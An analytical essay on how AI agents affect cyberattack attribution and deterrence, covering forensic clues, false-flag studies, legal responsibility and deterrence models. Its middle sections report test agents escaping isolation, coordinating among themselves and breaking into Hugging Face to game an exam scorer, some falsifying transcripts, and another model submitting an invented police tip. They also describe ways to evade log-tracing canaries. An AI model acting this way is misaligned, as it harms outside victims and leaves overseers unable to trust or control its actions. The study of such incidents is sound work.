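A company that finds an intruder in its network usually has to work out who was responsible from the traces left behind. Investigators have done this with human hackers for decades, with mixed success. AI agents remove some of the clues investigators rely on and make others easier to forge, but an agent that runs on a commercial model also leaves a record with the model's supplier.

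### The evidence investigators use

Investigators compare the traces of an attack with records of earlier ones, and intelligence agencies add what they learn in secret.

| Evidence | What it can show | What AI agents change |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure: the servers, internet addresses and accounts behind an attack | Links to earlier attacks, sometimes a payment or a name | An agent still has to connect from somewhere, but can set up and abandon servers faster |
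| Code: the malicious programs | A shared author or supplier | A model can write new code each time or imitate a known group's |
| Habits: which techniques the intruder uses, and in what order | Resemblance to a known group | Agents on the same model may all behave alike, or follow another group's published profile |
| Working hours | The attacker's time zone and holidays | An agent works whenever its operator likes |
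| Language: spelling mistakes, keyboard settings, notes in the code | The attacker's native language | A model writes fluently in many languages and can add mistakes on request |
| Intelligence sources: informants, intercepted messages, access to the attacker's own computers | Who gave the orders | Little, while people still give orders and read the results |

Hackers forged clues about who was behind an attack before they had AI. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea was a false flag, meaning it was made to look like another party's work. Its code included a feature planted to point to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Researchers noticed that the feature did not fit the rest of the program, and American prosecutors later charged officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with the attack. Forging one clue is fairly easy, but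 forging a consistent set takes more work, and a language model can do much of it.

Evidence from intelligence sources is the hardest to fake. Dutch intelligence officers reportedly got into a Russian hacking group's network in 2014 and used a security camera in the corridor to watch people come and go. Such a camera wouldn't show an AI agent, but it might show the agent's operator. Agents could still leave fewer messages to intercept, because one person running a hundred agents has fewer colleagues to write to.

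### One model, five identities

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent can copy a known hacking group's habits by giving one model, Claude Opus 4.6, five identities. APT, or advanced persistent threat, is the security industry's term for a skilled group, often state-backed, that works its way into a network over a long period. The researchers wrote the instructions for each identity from a public catalogue of that group's techniques. Three groups were Russian (APT28, APT29 and APT44), one was Chinese (APT41) and the fifth was Lazarus.

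Each agent attacked two practice networks. One, with about 20 machines, imitated a technology company. The other, with about 15, imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency in a military exercise. An AI defender had half an hour to prepare before each attack. The researchers repeated everything with a second, smaller defending model, for a total of 20 experiments.

All ten attacks on the business network succeeded, taking over between 2 and 12 machines. The ten on the military network failed or stalled, mainly because barriers inside the network kept the intruders near the edge. Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models, so the military result is weak evidence of what current agents can do.

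On the business network, 55 percent (Lazarus) to 80 percent (APT29) of the techniques the agents used appeared in the catalogue entry for the assigned group. The paper concludes that false flags become "trivially accessible to any actor with model access".

The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. A match of 80 percent identifies a group only if the attack matches other groups much less well, and the figures do not include that comparison. Most hackers use many of these techniques. All 20 attacks began with scanning the network, looking for services on it and guessing passwords. The agents also reproduced only 4 to 34 percent of the catalogued techniques that they could have used on these networks. According to the paper's discussion, their behaviour bore little resemblance to that of the assigned groups, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that an observer could plausibly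 mistake them for the real ones.

The experiment also did not include a blind test of whether analysts could name the attacker without knowing the assigned identity. The researchers scored each attack against the same catalogue they had used to write the agent's instructions. The agents wrote no custom malware and did not try to disguise their communications or clean up afterwards, so an analyst would have lacked much of the evidence that real investigations use. Alias Robotics, the security company that led the study, made both the software that ran the agents and the smaller defending model. It has a commercial interest in customers taking AI attackers seriously.

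In eight of the ten business attacks, the agents took over the same one of the defender's security tools, whichever group they were imitating, and no group's profile mentions this. Investigators may therefore be able to tell from such habits which model carried out an attack, but not who gave it the job. Claude was the only attacking model, so this could be one of its quirks.

### Who knew what about the Hugging Face intrusion

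In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The case shows how an attack was attributed when the company behind the agents was willing to admit it. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and Hugging Face's side comes partly from its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
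| 27 June to 7 July | Nothing, since the attack had not begun | Staff traced odd activity on its research network to a security test, let the test go on, later shut down a compromised system, then resumed testing |
| 11 to 16 July | It found and removed an intruder. On 16 July it announced that AI agents had attacked it, that it did not know which model they used, and that it had told the police | Nothing about the attack before the announcement |
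| 17 July | One of its customers, OpenAI, asked whether the attack had affected its data | It thought it might be one of the victims |
| 19 July | Nothing new | An alert revealed unusual activity in its test systems, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | It learned that the agents were OpenAI's | It found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and worked out that its own agents were responsible |
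| 21 July | | It told the public |

The link between OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion emerged almost by accident. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them. (Willison puts OpenAI's first contact on 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI does.) Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The server name alone would have been weak evidence, since an intruder could have been using OpenAI's systems as a relay. The fact that both companies had separately found the same stolen credentials was much stronger evidence.

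Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the ten days from the start of the intrusion. OpenAI says it told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but that it missed earlier signs that could have prompted a faster response. Outsiders have not checked that account. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined what the agents did in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but not OpenAI's response.

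Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events but could not identify the attacker by itself. If a criminal gang or an intelligence service had run the agents, nobody would have phoned to ask about the credentials.

### What "intent" means when a program acts

Tom's Hardware reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets and ignored anything a human attacker could sell. That made an ordinary thief less likely, but a spy might want the same datasets. Few investigators would have guessed the intruder's actual motive, which was to cheat on an exam.

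METR's investigators could read the agents' reasoning. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible test tasks. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it, whereas OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for the answers. Some recognised that the attack went beyond their task but joined anyway.

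The agents intended to break in, in the sense that they planned it and kept trying. OpenAI did not intend the break-in, so a court would probably ask whether the company had been careful enough, given that it had turned off some safeguards for the test and relied on isolation that failed. A foreign government hit by such an attack would want to know whether anyone had ordered it, but would not have access to the agents' reasoning, which METR read.

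That reasoning is also imperfect evidence. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both could be true if they describe different records, so an investigator needs to know which records an agent could alter.

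A smaller case raises the question of intent more sharply. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a tip. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields blank. The site marked the tip as spam and did not forward it. The police learned of it on 7 October, when Anthropic told them.

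A person who wrote that sentence without having seen anyone would be lying to the police. Claude had no memory of seeing anyone, but a plausible tip fitted the task it had been given, and nobody at Anthropic wanted detectives to follow a false lead. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. If the site had forwarded the tip, though, a detective could not have traced the simulated witness, because tip lines expect anonymous callers and only Anthropic's records connected the tip to a machine.

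Investigators can rerun a model's decision with the facts changed, which they can't do with a human suspect. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude had reached the open internet from a test, according to Fortune (2026). When Anthropic later assessed incidents of this kind, it edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of harm. This counts against the explanation that the model simply thought it was in an exercise.

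### When the model's supplier keeps records

Those reviews were possible because Anthropic and OpenAI had kept logs. An agent that runs on a hosted model sends everything it reads to the model's provider, which stores it under a customer's account. A human hacker leaves no such record when deciding what to do next.

AI suppliers' ability to see how their tools are used has already helped to catch attackers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. According to *Who Owns This Agent?*, a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool to carry it out. Anthropic could see the instructions given to the tool as well as the damage. But an account doesn't necessarily identify the person using it, who may have given a false name or stolen someone else's login, and outsiders cannot check a company's claim that a particular government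 was behind an attack.

The harder problem is linking a victim's report to the right account. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes that an authorised body, such as the police, plant a "canary", a distinctive marker, where the agent will read it. The body notes when the agent reads the canary and asks suppliers to search their logs for that short period. The simplest canary is an invented reference number. In the tests, a text search found every number that reached the model, but ordinary processing of web pages sometimes removed the number first.

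A malicious operator can have software rewrite all incoming text, which would destroy a reference number. The researchers therefore also used properties that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. Each property is common on its own, so the police would secretly choose a combination. The conversation tests used 30 properties, which gives 142,506 possible sets of five. The supplier then looks for sessions that show at least three or four of the chosen five.

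| Kind of agent | Marked sessions found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after the operator targets the known list of properties | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 96% | 83% | 19% | 1.5% |
| Web reading | 97% | 96% | 94% | 10.6% |
| Hacking | 96% | 93% | 71% | 3.6% |

Evasion makes the operator's agent less effective, because the properties are part of what the agent needs to understand. In separate runs, targeted rewriting cut the share of practice hacking challenges the agent solved from 39 to 17 percent, and from 31 to 9 percent with more canaries.

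If 10,000 sessions were active when a hacking agent read the canary, a search would probably find the agent's session, but it would also flag about 360 unrelated ones. If the errors were independent, planting a second canary with a new secret combination would leave about 13 unrelated sessions, and a third would usually leave none. The errors probably aren't fully independent, because a session that happens to resemble one combination may well resemble another. The researchers rightly treat the result as a list of candidates for people to review.

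The tests used synthetic conversations, archived web pages and home-made hacking challenges, so they don't show how the search would perform on a supplier's live logs. The false-match rate for hacking comes from only 150 sessions. The police also have to reach the agent while it is still active. After an attack, they can only search for something unusual that the agent happened to read, such as an odd file name on the victim's network. The stolen credentials served as a similar search clue in the Hugging Face case, though nobody had planted them for that purpose.

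Investigators can't trace an attack through a supplier's logs if the operators ran the model on their own computers, because no supplier has logs of it. Hugging Face could not tell whether its attacker had used a hosted model or an open one that anyone can download. It analysed the attack with a downloaded Chinese model, GLM-5.2, partly because hosted models refused to process logs full of attack commands. An attacker can also run a downloaded model, or pay a supplier in a country that won't answer requests from foreign police.

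Suppliers' logs are therefore most useful for tracing accidents, careless criminals and attackers who need the strongest models. A patient intelligence service has good reason to run its own model, although the 2025 case suggests that state-backed groups do not always do so.

### When is a state responsible?

Tracing an attack to a person does not make a government responsible for it. The usual legal reference is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, argue that the simplest case falls under Article 4, which treats the conduct of a state's organs as conduct of the state. If a military cyber command deploys an agent, the intrusion is the state's conduct whether a soldier or a program carried it out. Under Article 7, a state also answers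 for organs that exceed their orders, so a government could hardly avoid responsibility by saying that its agent had gone too far. Whether the act broke a particular rule may still depend on intent.

The test is much stricter for private groups. Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled, in a case about American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, that financing, organising and equipping a group, and even selecting its targets, were not enough, because the state had to have effective control of the particular operation. A government that pays a hacking firm and suggests targets might therefore avoid responsibility, whether the firm uses people or agents. Agents could make control easier to prove in one respect, because someone has to write down their instructions, but a court would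 need to obtain them.

A company's runaway test falls outside both articles unless the state ordered it. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a foreign ministry, the United States would not have been responsible for the intrusion itself, although the ministry's government could have argued that the United States should have prevented it. In the first days, that government might have known only that American servers were involved. The Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, says that even when an attack is launched from a government's own systems, that is usually not enough evidence to attribute it to that government.

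Malik and colleagues would require several independent pieces of technical evidence that point to the same state. Their example is NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. When American prosecutors charged six GRU officers in 2020, they cited code from the group's earlier attacks and infrastructure that overlapped with a 2016 intrusion into the World Anti-Doping Agency. Today an AI agent could copy published code in minutes, but getting control of servers the GRU had used would be much harder. A similar case would therefore now depend more on infrastructure and intelligence sources.

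The responsibility of individual commanders is even harder to establish. No public record shows who authorised NotPetya to spread beyond Ukraine, and an agent may do its damage long after someone approves its use. In 2004 the appeals court of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that superiors were liable only if they had information that put them on notice of crimes, and that knowing of a mere risk was not enough. The International Criminal Court's statute is stricter with military commanders, who can be liable if they should have known about the crimes. A commander who knew in general terms what an agent could do might therefore escape conviction under the tribunal's standard but not under the International Criminal Court's.

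## Does weaker attribution make attacks harder to deter?

To retaliate for a cyberattack, a government doesn't need evidence that would convince a court, but it has to be fairly sure who did it. An attacker who can keep the government unsure may escape punishment, and so may be more willing to attack. How much more willing depends on what each side stands to gain and lose.

### Two calculations

Deterrence by punishment works if an attacker expects to lose more than it gains. An attacker that would gain 10 from an attack and lose 40 if punished comes out ahead on average as long as the chance that the victim identifies and punishes it is below 0.25. Deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimate of that chance, so an attacker that wrongly believes AI agents have made it untraceable is as hard to deter as one that is right.

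The victim also has to consider that it may punish the wrong party. Suppose it gains v from punishing the guilty party and loses w from punishing an innocent one. If its confidence in its suspect is q, its expected gain from retaliating is qv − (1 − q)w, which is positive only if q is greater than w/(v + w). If v is 1 and w is 4, the victim should retaliate only if it is more than 80 percent sure. Below that, it does better to tolerate the attack. Edwards (2017) also models the conditions under which tolerating an attack is rational.

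The victim's threshold limits the attacker's risk of punishment. If investigators become more than 80 percent sure of the culprit after 40 percent of attacks, the attacker in the example faces a 0.4 chance of punishment and holds back. If forged clues cut that share to 20 percent, the attacker goes ahead. The victim could threaten a punishment that makes the attacker lose 60, which would deter it even at a 0.2 chance. But a harsher punishment usually does more harm when it hits an innocent country. If w rises to 9, the victim has to be 90 percent sure, which will happen less often, so heavier threats can't always make up for weaker evidence.

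### When there are several suspects

A real victim usually has more than one suspect. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several potential attackers. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then sees a signal that represents all its evidence, such as the servers involved and the style of the code. By the same reasoning as above, the defender punishes any suspect it is confident enough is guilty.

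The defender can make three kinds of mistake. It can miss an attack, as Iran did when it blamed faulty parts for nuclear centrifuge failures caused by the Stuxnet malware. It can see an attack that never happened, as the US Democratic National Committee did in 2018 when it reported an apparent Russian intrusion that turned out to be a test paid for by the party's Michigan branch. Or it can blame the wrong attacker.

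When a defender might blame the wrong party, one attacker's behaviour can make another harder to deter. Suppose a defender suspects two countries, A and B, that attack equally often, and finds evidence that an attack by A is five times as likely to leave as an attack by B. The defender is 83 percent sure that A was responsible, which is enough to retaliate. If B then starts to attack twice as often, the same evidence makes the defender only 71 percent sure, and A escapes punishment even though its own behaviour hasn't changed. A now has a reason to attack more, because its attacks are more easily mistaken for B's.

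This does not lead to ever more attacks. If A also doubled its attacks, the defender would be 83 percent sure again and would resume punishing it. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model settles at a single set of attack rates because suspicion depends on how often each country attacks relative to the others. But if any one attacker becomes more aggressive, all of them attack more often. Baliga and colleagues therefore criticise the US cyber strategy of 2018 for concentrating on Russia and China, since smaller attackers that Washington ignores make the two large ones less suspect.

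AI adds to the number of suspects. Otto (2026) writes in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that Anthropic's report described operations that included Chinese undergraduates producing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. Suppose investigators have evidence that is 20 times as likely to come from the culprit as from any other suspect, and all the suspects seemed equally likely beforehand. They can be 91 percent sure who did it if there are three suspects, but only 69 percent sure if there are ten.

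### When better evidence backfires

In the model, some improvements in attribution always strengthen deterrence, such as reducing false alarms or detecting more attacks whose culprit is clear. But better detection can weaken deterrence if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute.

Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example in which Israel and Saudi Arabia might attack Iran, which retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. The table gives each country 150 opportunities to attack. At first, Iran misses a third of all attacks. It then buys sensors that detect every Israeli attack, but the Israeli attacks it used to miss now appear to come from Saudi Arabia. The first and last rows show the model's outcomes, and the two middle rows show how the first leads to the last.

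| Stage | Israeli attacks | Saudi attacks | Attacks that look Israeli (share that are) | Attacks that look Saudi (share that are) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new sensors | 120 | 75 | 105 (76%) | 25 (100%) |
| New sensors, same behaviour | 120 | 75 | 105 (76%) | 65 (38%) |
| Saudi Arabia reacts | 120 | 150 | 130 (62%) | 90 (56%) |
| Israel reacts | 150 | 150 | 150 (67%) | 100 (50%) |

Once the sensors are running, most attacks that look Saudi are really Israeli, so Iran stops punishing Saudi Arabia for them. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, which makes Iran too unsure to punish Israel either. Iran detects more attacks and suffers 300 instead of 195.

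Better identification can also weaken deterrence. If American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, an attack from North Korean servers without that code looks less likely to be North Korea's than before, so the United States becomes less willing to retaliate for it. In the model's example, the code turns up in only a quarter of attacks, too few to deter North Korea by itself. After the discovery, North Korea goes from attacking at one opportunity in four to attacking at one in three.

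These examples show what can happen, but not how often. Iran's confidence started barely above its threshold, and the attackers knew which clues it could read. Still, the Hugging Face intrusion shows that defenders can get good at noticing AI agents without being able to tell whose they are. If many defenders improve in that way, attackers will be able to hide among more agents that have been detected but not attributed.

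### Catalytic attacks

In a catalytic attack, a third party wants the victim to punish somebody else, whereas most attackers who forge evidence want to avoid punishment. The idea dates from the Cold War, when strategists worried that a smaller country might set off a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) describes a scenario in which someone steals the plans for a new fighter jet from an American company. The intrusion seems to come from China, but other countries could easily have made it look that way. The paper recommends that the United States retaliate aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and hold back when it isn't. This is sensible advice against clumsy forgeries, but a very good forgery could make the origin seem clear and lead the United States to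 retaliate against the wrong country.

A catalytic attack is most dangerous when the victim already expects trouble from the country the attacker wants to frame. Suppose the planted evidence is only twice as likely if that country is guilty as if it isn't. In a quiet year, a victim who starts out 20 percent sure of that country's guilt ends up 33 percent sure. In a crisis, a victim who starts at 70 percent ends at 82 percent, which is enough to retaliate if the threshold is 80 percent.

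Something similar happened by accident in 1998. While the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, hackers who appeared to be in Abu Dhabi began taking data from its military computers. According to Baliga and colleagues, investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

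No third party is known to have used a cyberattack to start a war between two other countries. One reason may be that governments demand more certainty before going to war than before imposing sanctions. For example, if attacking an innocent country would be 19 times as bad as attacking the guilty one would be good, a government needs to be at least 95 percent sure who is guilty. A third party that frames one country for attacking another also risks making enemies of both if the forgery fails. AI agents make it easier to forge a consistent set of clues, but they don't reduce that risk much unless they also make the real culprit harder to find.

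### Why sceptics think the problem is exaggerated

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014), Rid and Buchanan argue that confidence in attribution comes in degrees and depends partly on how much effort a government makes. An agency may not bother to trace an intrusion that did no obvious damage, but it will put far more people and money into tracing one that did. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in 2015 that this makes deterrence strongest against large attacks, where it matters most. Hackers can often hide a small attack, but a large one needs more preparation, gives them more chances to make a mistake and provokes a bigger investigation.

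Context also reduces the number of suspects. Stuxnet's makers had to know the technical details of Iran's centrifuges and test the program on machines of the same type, which few governments could have done. *Honing Cyber Attribution* proposes working out in advance which states have both the means and the motive to sponsor an attack, so that investigators accuse fewer innocent states.

Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, argues that a victim may not need to identify its attacker. An attacker who wants to force a change in policy has to make clear what change they want, which reveals an interest the victim can damage in return. For example, Russia could retaliate against something all NATO members value without knowing which of them had attacked it. Blagden admits that this may punish innocent states and civilians. This approach also doesn't help against spies and thieves who demand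 nothing, or against a catalytic attacker, who can make a demand in another country's name.

AI weakens some of these arguments more than others. A serious attack will still prompt a thorough investigation. The means required for an attack are now weaker evidence of who was responsible, because small groups can do things that once required a government. But an attack on specialised machinery may still require rare equipment and inside knowledge. Motive remains useful, except when someone forges evidence against the obvious suspect or when AI agents attack without human orders.

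Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), three researchers at the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, are more worried. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they point out that a nuclear attacker could not expect to remain unidentified, because satellites detect missile launches and scientists can analyse the debris of a bomb. They fear that AI could produce cyberattacks or slow-acting biological weapons that nobody could confidently trace to their source. They present this as a possibility and give no example, but it exposes a weakness in the sceptics' case, because even a large investigation will fail if the attacker has left no evidence.

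### The record of attributions and sanctions

Governments often name culprits. Egloff notes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at doing so and that, contrary to conventional wisdom, much of the significant activity is now publicly attributed.

The European Union's sanctions list for cyberattacks gives a rough measure. In May 2025 it had 17 people and 4 organisations, according to UNN's *EU extends sanctions for cyberattacks until 2026*. In March 2026 the EU added two people and three companies, according to Paganini (2026) in *EU sanctions Chinese and Iranian actors over cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*. One of the companies, Integrity Technology Group in China, had supported operations that compromised over 65,000 devices in six member states. In July the EU added eight people and four organisations, according to *Cyber-Attacks Regime* by Malta's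 Sanctions Monitoring Board. If the EU removed nobody, the list has grown from 21 names in May 2025 to 38, with 27 people and 11 organisations. Britain announced its own cyber sanctions at the same time as the EU in July, which Zagaris (2026) describes as a first in *EU Imposes Sanctions on Russia for Cyber-Attacks and Destabilizing Activities*.

Starks (2026) reports in *Treasury sanctions alleged Iranian hackers as part of ‘economic D-Day’* that the US Treasury sanctioned alleged Iranian hackers on 24 August 2026, a week after prosecutors unsealed an indictment of people affiliated with the Mabna Institute, an Iranian organisation. American prosecutors had charged nine people linked to the institute in 2018. In November France blamed Iran-backed hackers for compromising hundreds of refrigerator components in supermarkets, local shops and agricultural facilities, according to Jones (2026)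 in *France attributes grocery hacks to Iran-backed threat actors*.

This record supports the sceptics on attribution, but it is less reassuring about deterrence. Blagden lists attacks on American banks, the oil company Saudi Aramco, the Sands casino company and Sony Pictures between 2012 and 2014. Investigators identified the culprits, and the United States was far stronger than Iran and North Korea, the countries it blamed, but the threat of retaliation had not prevented the attacks. Some attackers don't try to hide. SecurityWeek's *Pro-Russian Hackers Claim Responsibility for Major Cyberattack on Norway’s Public Digital Services* (2026) reports that a pro-Russian group called Server Killers claimed responsibility for an attack on Norwegian government services in August 2026.

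The likely explanation is that punishment is often too mild to deter. If an attack is worth 10 to the attacker and sanctions take away 5, the attacker still gains 5, even when the victim is certain to identify the culprit. A hacker who lives in Russia and keeps no money in Europe loses little from an EU asset freeze. A company that rents out servers to foreign customers has more to lose, which may be why the July list included one, Media Land. Having a mild punishment available can even weaken deterrence. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, adding a less destructive weapon can leave the defender worse off, because the defender is tempted to use that weapon where it would otherwise have used a stronger one.

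A government that knows who carried out an attack may still not know how severely to respond. *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'* argues that cyber operations have several stages and purposes and cause harm indirectly, so it is hard to judge how much of that harm to blame on the attacker.

The record also omits the most informative cases, which are attacks that nobody traced and attacks that someone considered and abandoned. Blagden argues that deterrence helps explain why great powers have not used their most capable cyber weapons on each other. The evidence fits that explanation, but it also fits the possibility that they had little to gain. Targets with powerful protectors still come under attack. In November 2026, attackers hit systems at the US Treasury, the CIA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to *US Treasury hit with cyberattack hours after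 CIA breach* (Ancell, 2026). If the aim was espionage, this is weak evidence about whether the same attackers would dare to cause a blackout.

Weaker attribution would change little for the many attacks that already go almost unpunished. It would matter most for sabotage severe enough to bring heavy retaliation. Governments will investigate those attacks hardest, but they also need to be most certain who was responsible before they retaliate.

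### What defence can replace

Deterrence by denial doesn't depend on knowing who the attacker is, so better defences can make up for a good deal of lost attribution. In the first example, an attack that gained 10 was worthwhile unless the chance of punishment was at least 0.25. If better defences let only three attacks in ten succeed, the expected gain falls to 3, and a 0.075 chance of punishment is enough to deter the attack, provided the victim also punishes failed attempts.

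Strong defenses deter attackers less if each new attempt costs almost nothing. Five independent attempts, each with a 30 percent chance, have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. AI agents can make far more than five attempts, so defenders have to notice the failed ones and fix the weaknesses they reveal. Good recovery plans also help by making success less valuable. For example, a hospital that can restore its records in an hour is a poor target for extortion.

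The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* argues that denial works better against criminals and other non-state groups than against major states, whose intelligence agencies can get through most defences with enough time and effort. Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025) goes further and argues that strategies relying mainly on defence and resilience are inadequate. Such claims are difficult to test. In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling*, Vonk, Kononova and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 variants of a cyberattack on infrastructure to compare defence with threats of punishment, but they had to take their estimates of how well each measure deters from experts and earlier studies.

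Governments can also disrupt an operation while it is under way. In August 2026 American authorities disrupted a China-backed campaign that had used hijacked internet-connected devices against important industries and federal agencies for years (Jones 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). Disruption makes the attacker lose equipment and time even if no one stands trial. It is also one of the few responses that would work against agents that have escaped from a test, because threats may not deter them. The threat of a lawsuit could still make their owners more careful.

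Defence also gives investigators time. If a country's power stations keep running after an attack, it can spend weeks finding out who was responsible. If its hospitals lose power, it will be under pressure to name a culprit within days, which is what a catalytic attacker would want.

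## Does a force deter if part of it is unmanned or fake?

Governments have long tried to convince potential invaders that they would fight for a place by stationing soldiers where an invader would have to kill them. Instead of soldiers, they can now station drones, sensors or decoys, which an invader could destroy without killing anyone.

### Soldiers as a commitment

A tripwire force is too small to stop an attack or delay it much, but its loss would draw its country into a war. In the classic account, from 1966, the economist Thomas Schelling asked what 7,000 American troops in West Berlin could do against the Red Army. "Bluntly, they can die," he answered, and he thought their deaths would leave the United States no way to back out (recounted in Reiter and Poast's *The Truth About Tripwires*, 2021). In Fearon's terms, the garrison tied the government's hands. A president can find loopholes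 in a treaty more easily than explain away dead soldiers. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, attributes the effect to nationalism and argues that scholars underestimate the effect because tripwires cost so little to set up.

Reiter and Poast doubt that deaths reliably produce a demand for war. In October 1941 attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 men, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent. The United States withdrew its peacekeepers from Beirut and Mogadishu after losing men there. Surveys give mixed results. In one, Americans disapproved more of a president who failed to carry out a threat if 20 Americans had died in the fighting. But Ward and Musgrave's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire* found that support for defending South Korea depended mainly on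 how people expected the war to go and what it would cost.

Reiter and Poast also argue that an attacker who expects a response may still try to win before it arrives. If the attacker overruns the tripwire force and digs in, the defender's government must decide whether to fight a much harder war to retake the territory.

Their main evidence is from Korea. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September, North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained. Stalin approved the invasion the following April, insisting that it be over before the Americans could react, and North Korea attacked in June.

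The case suggests that 20,000 soldiers deterred and a few hundred did not. But much else changed between the two decisions, including the first Soviet atomic test and the Communist victory in China's civil war. The United States went to war within days of the invasion, sooner than Stalin had expected, though he was right to worry about an American response.

West Berlin is the usual example of a tripwire that worked. According to Reiter and Poast, Soviet and East German records contain no plan to invade it, so there may have been no invasion to deter. The lack of a plan is weaker evidence than it seems, because leaders seldom plan an operation they already think is hopeless.

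*Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani, 2017), which covers the whole period since the Second World War, found that American allies were safer when more of America's forces were on their soil, and less safe when more of those forces were nearby but outside their territory. Both sides of the argument can accept this, since troops stationed in an allied country can both fight and be killed.

### When nobody is on board

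In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested how much it matters whether people are aboard an aircraft that is shot down. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team played American planners supporting an invented country, Dakastan, in a border dispute with its neighbour Katunia. In the scenario, Katunian forces shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. For four teams the aircraft was a Predator drone. For the other three it was a crewed plane, and all four people on board died. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

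| What the teams did or discussed | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed aircraft (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Recommended sending forces to recover remains or wreckage | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would escalate the conflict too far | 4 | 2 |
| Worried that a weak response would look bad | 3 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

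Teams that lost a drone proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. Most of them worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, but these teams didn't think losing a drone justified a war. Some joked, and one player asked where to bury the survivors. Teams that lost a crew were angrier, but they chose their targets carefully to limit Katunian casualties.

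Seven teams is a tiny sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If three teams would have recommended strikes whatever they lost, the chance that random assignment gave the crewed aircraft to exactly those three is 1 in 35.

Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 military officers about a similar incident, asking them to choose among five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the aircraft's pilot had survived. This suggests that the officers did not respond only to deaths. Neither test included a president facing re-election or an opponent who could hit back, and all the survey respondents were American.

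Two real incidents fit the pattern of states retaliating more for the loss of a crewed aircraft than for the loss of a drone. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But deaths do not always lead to strikes. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, the United States sent a large naval force to the area but did not attack.

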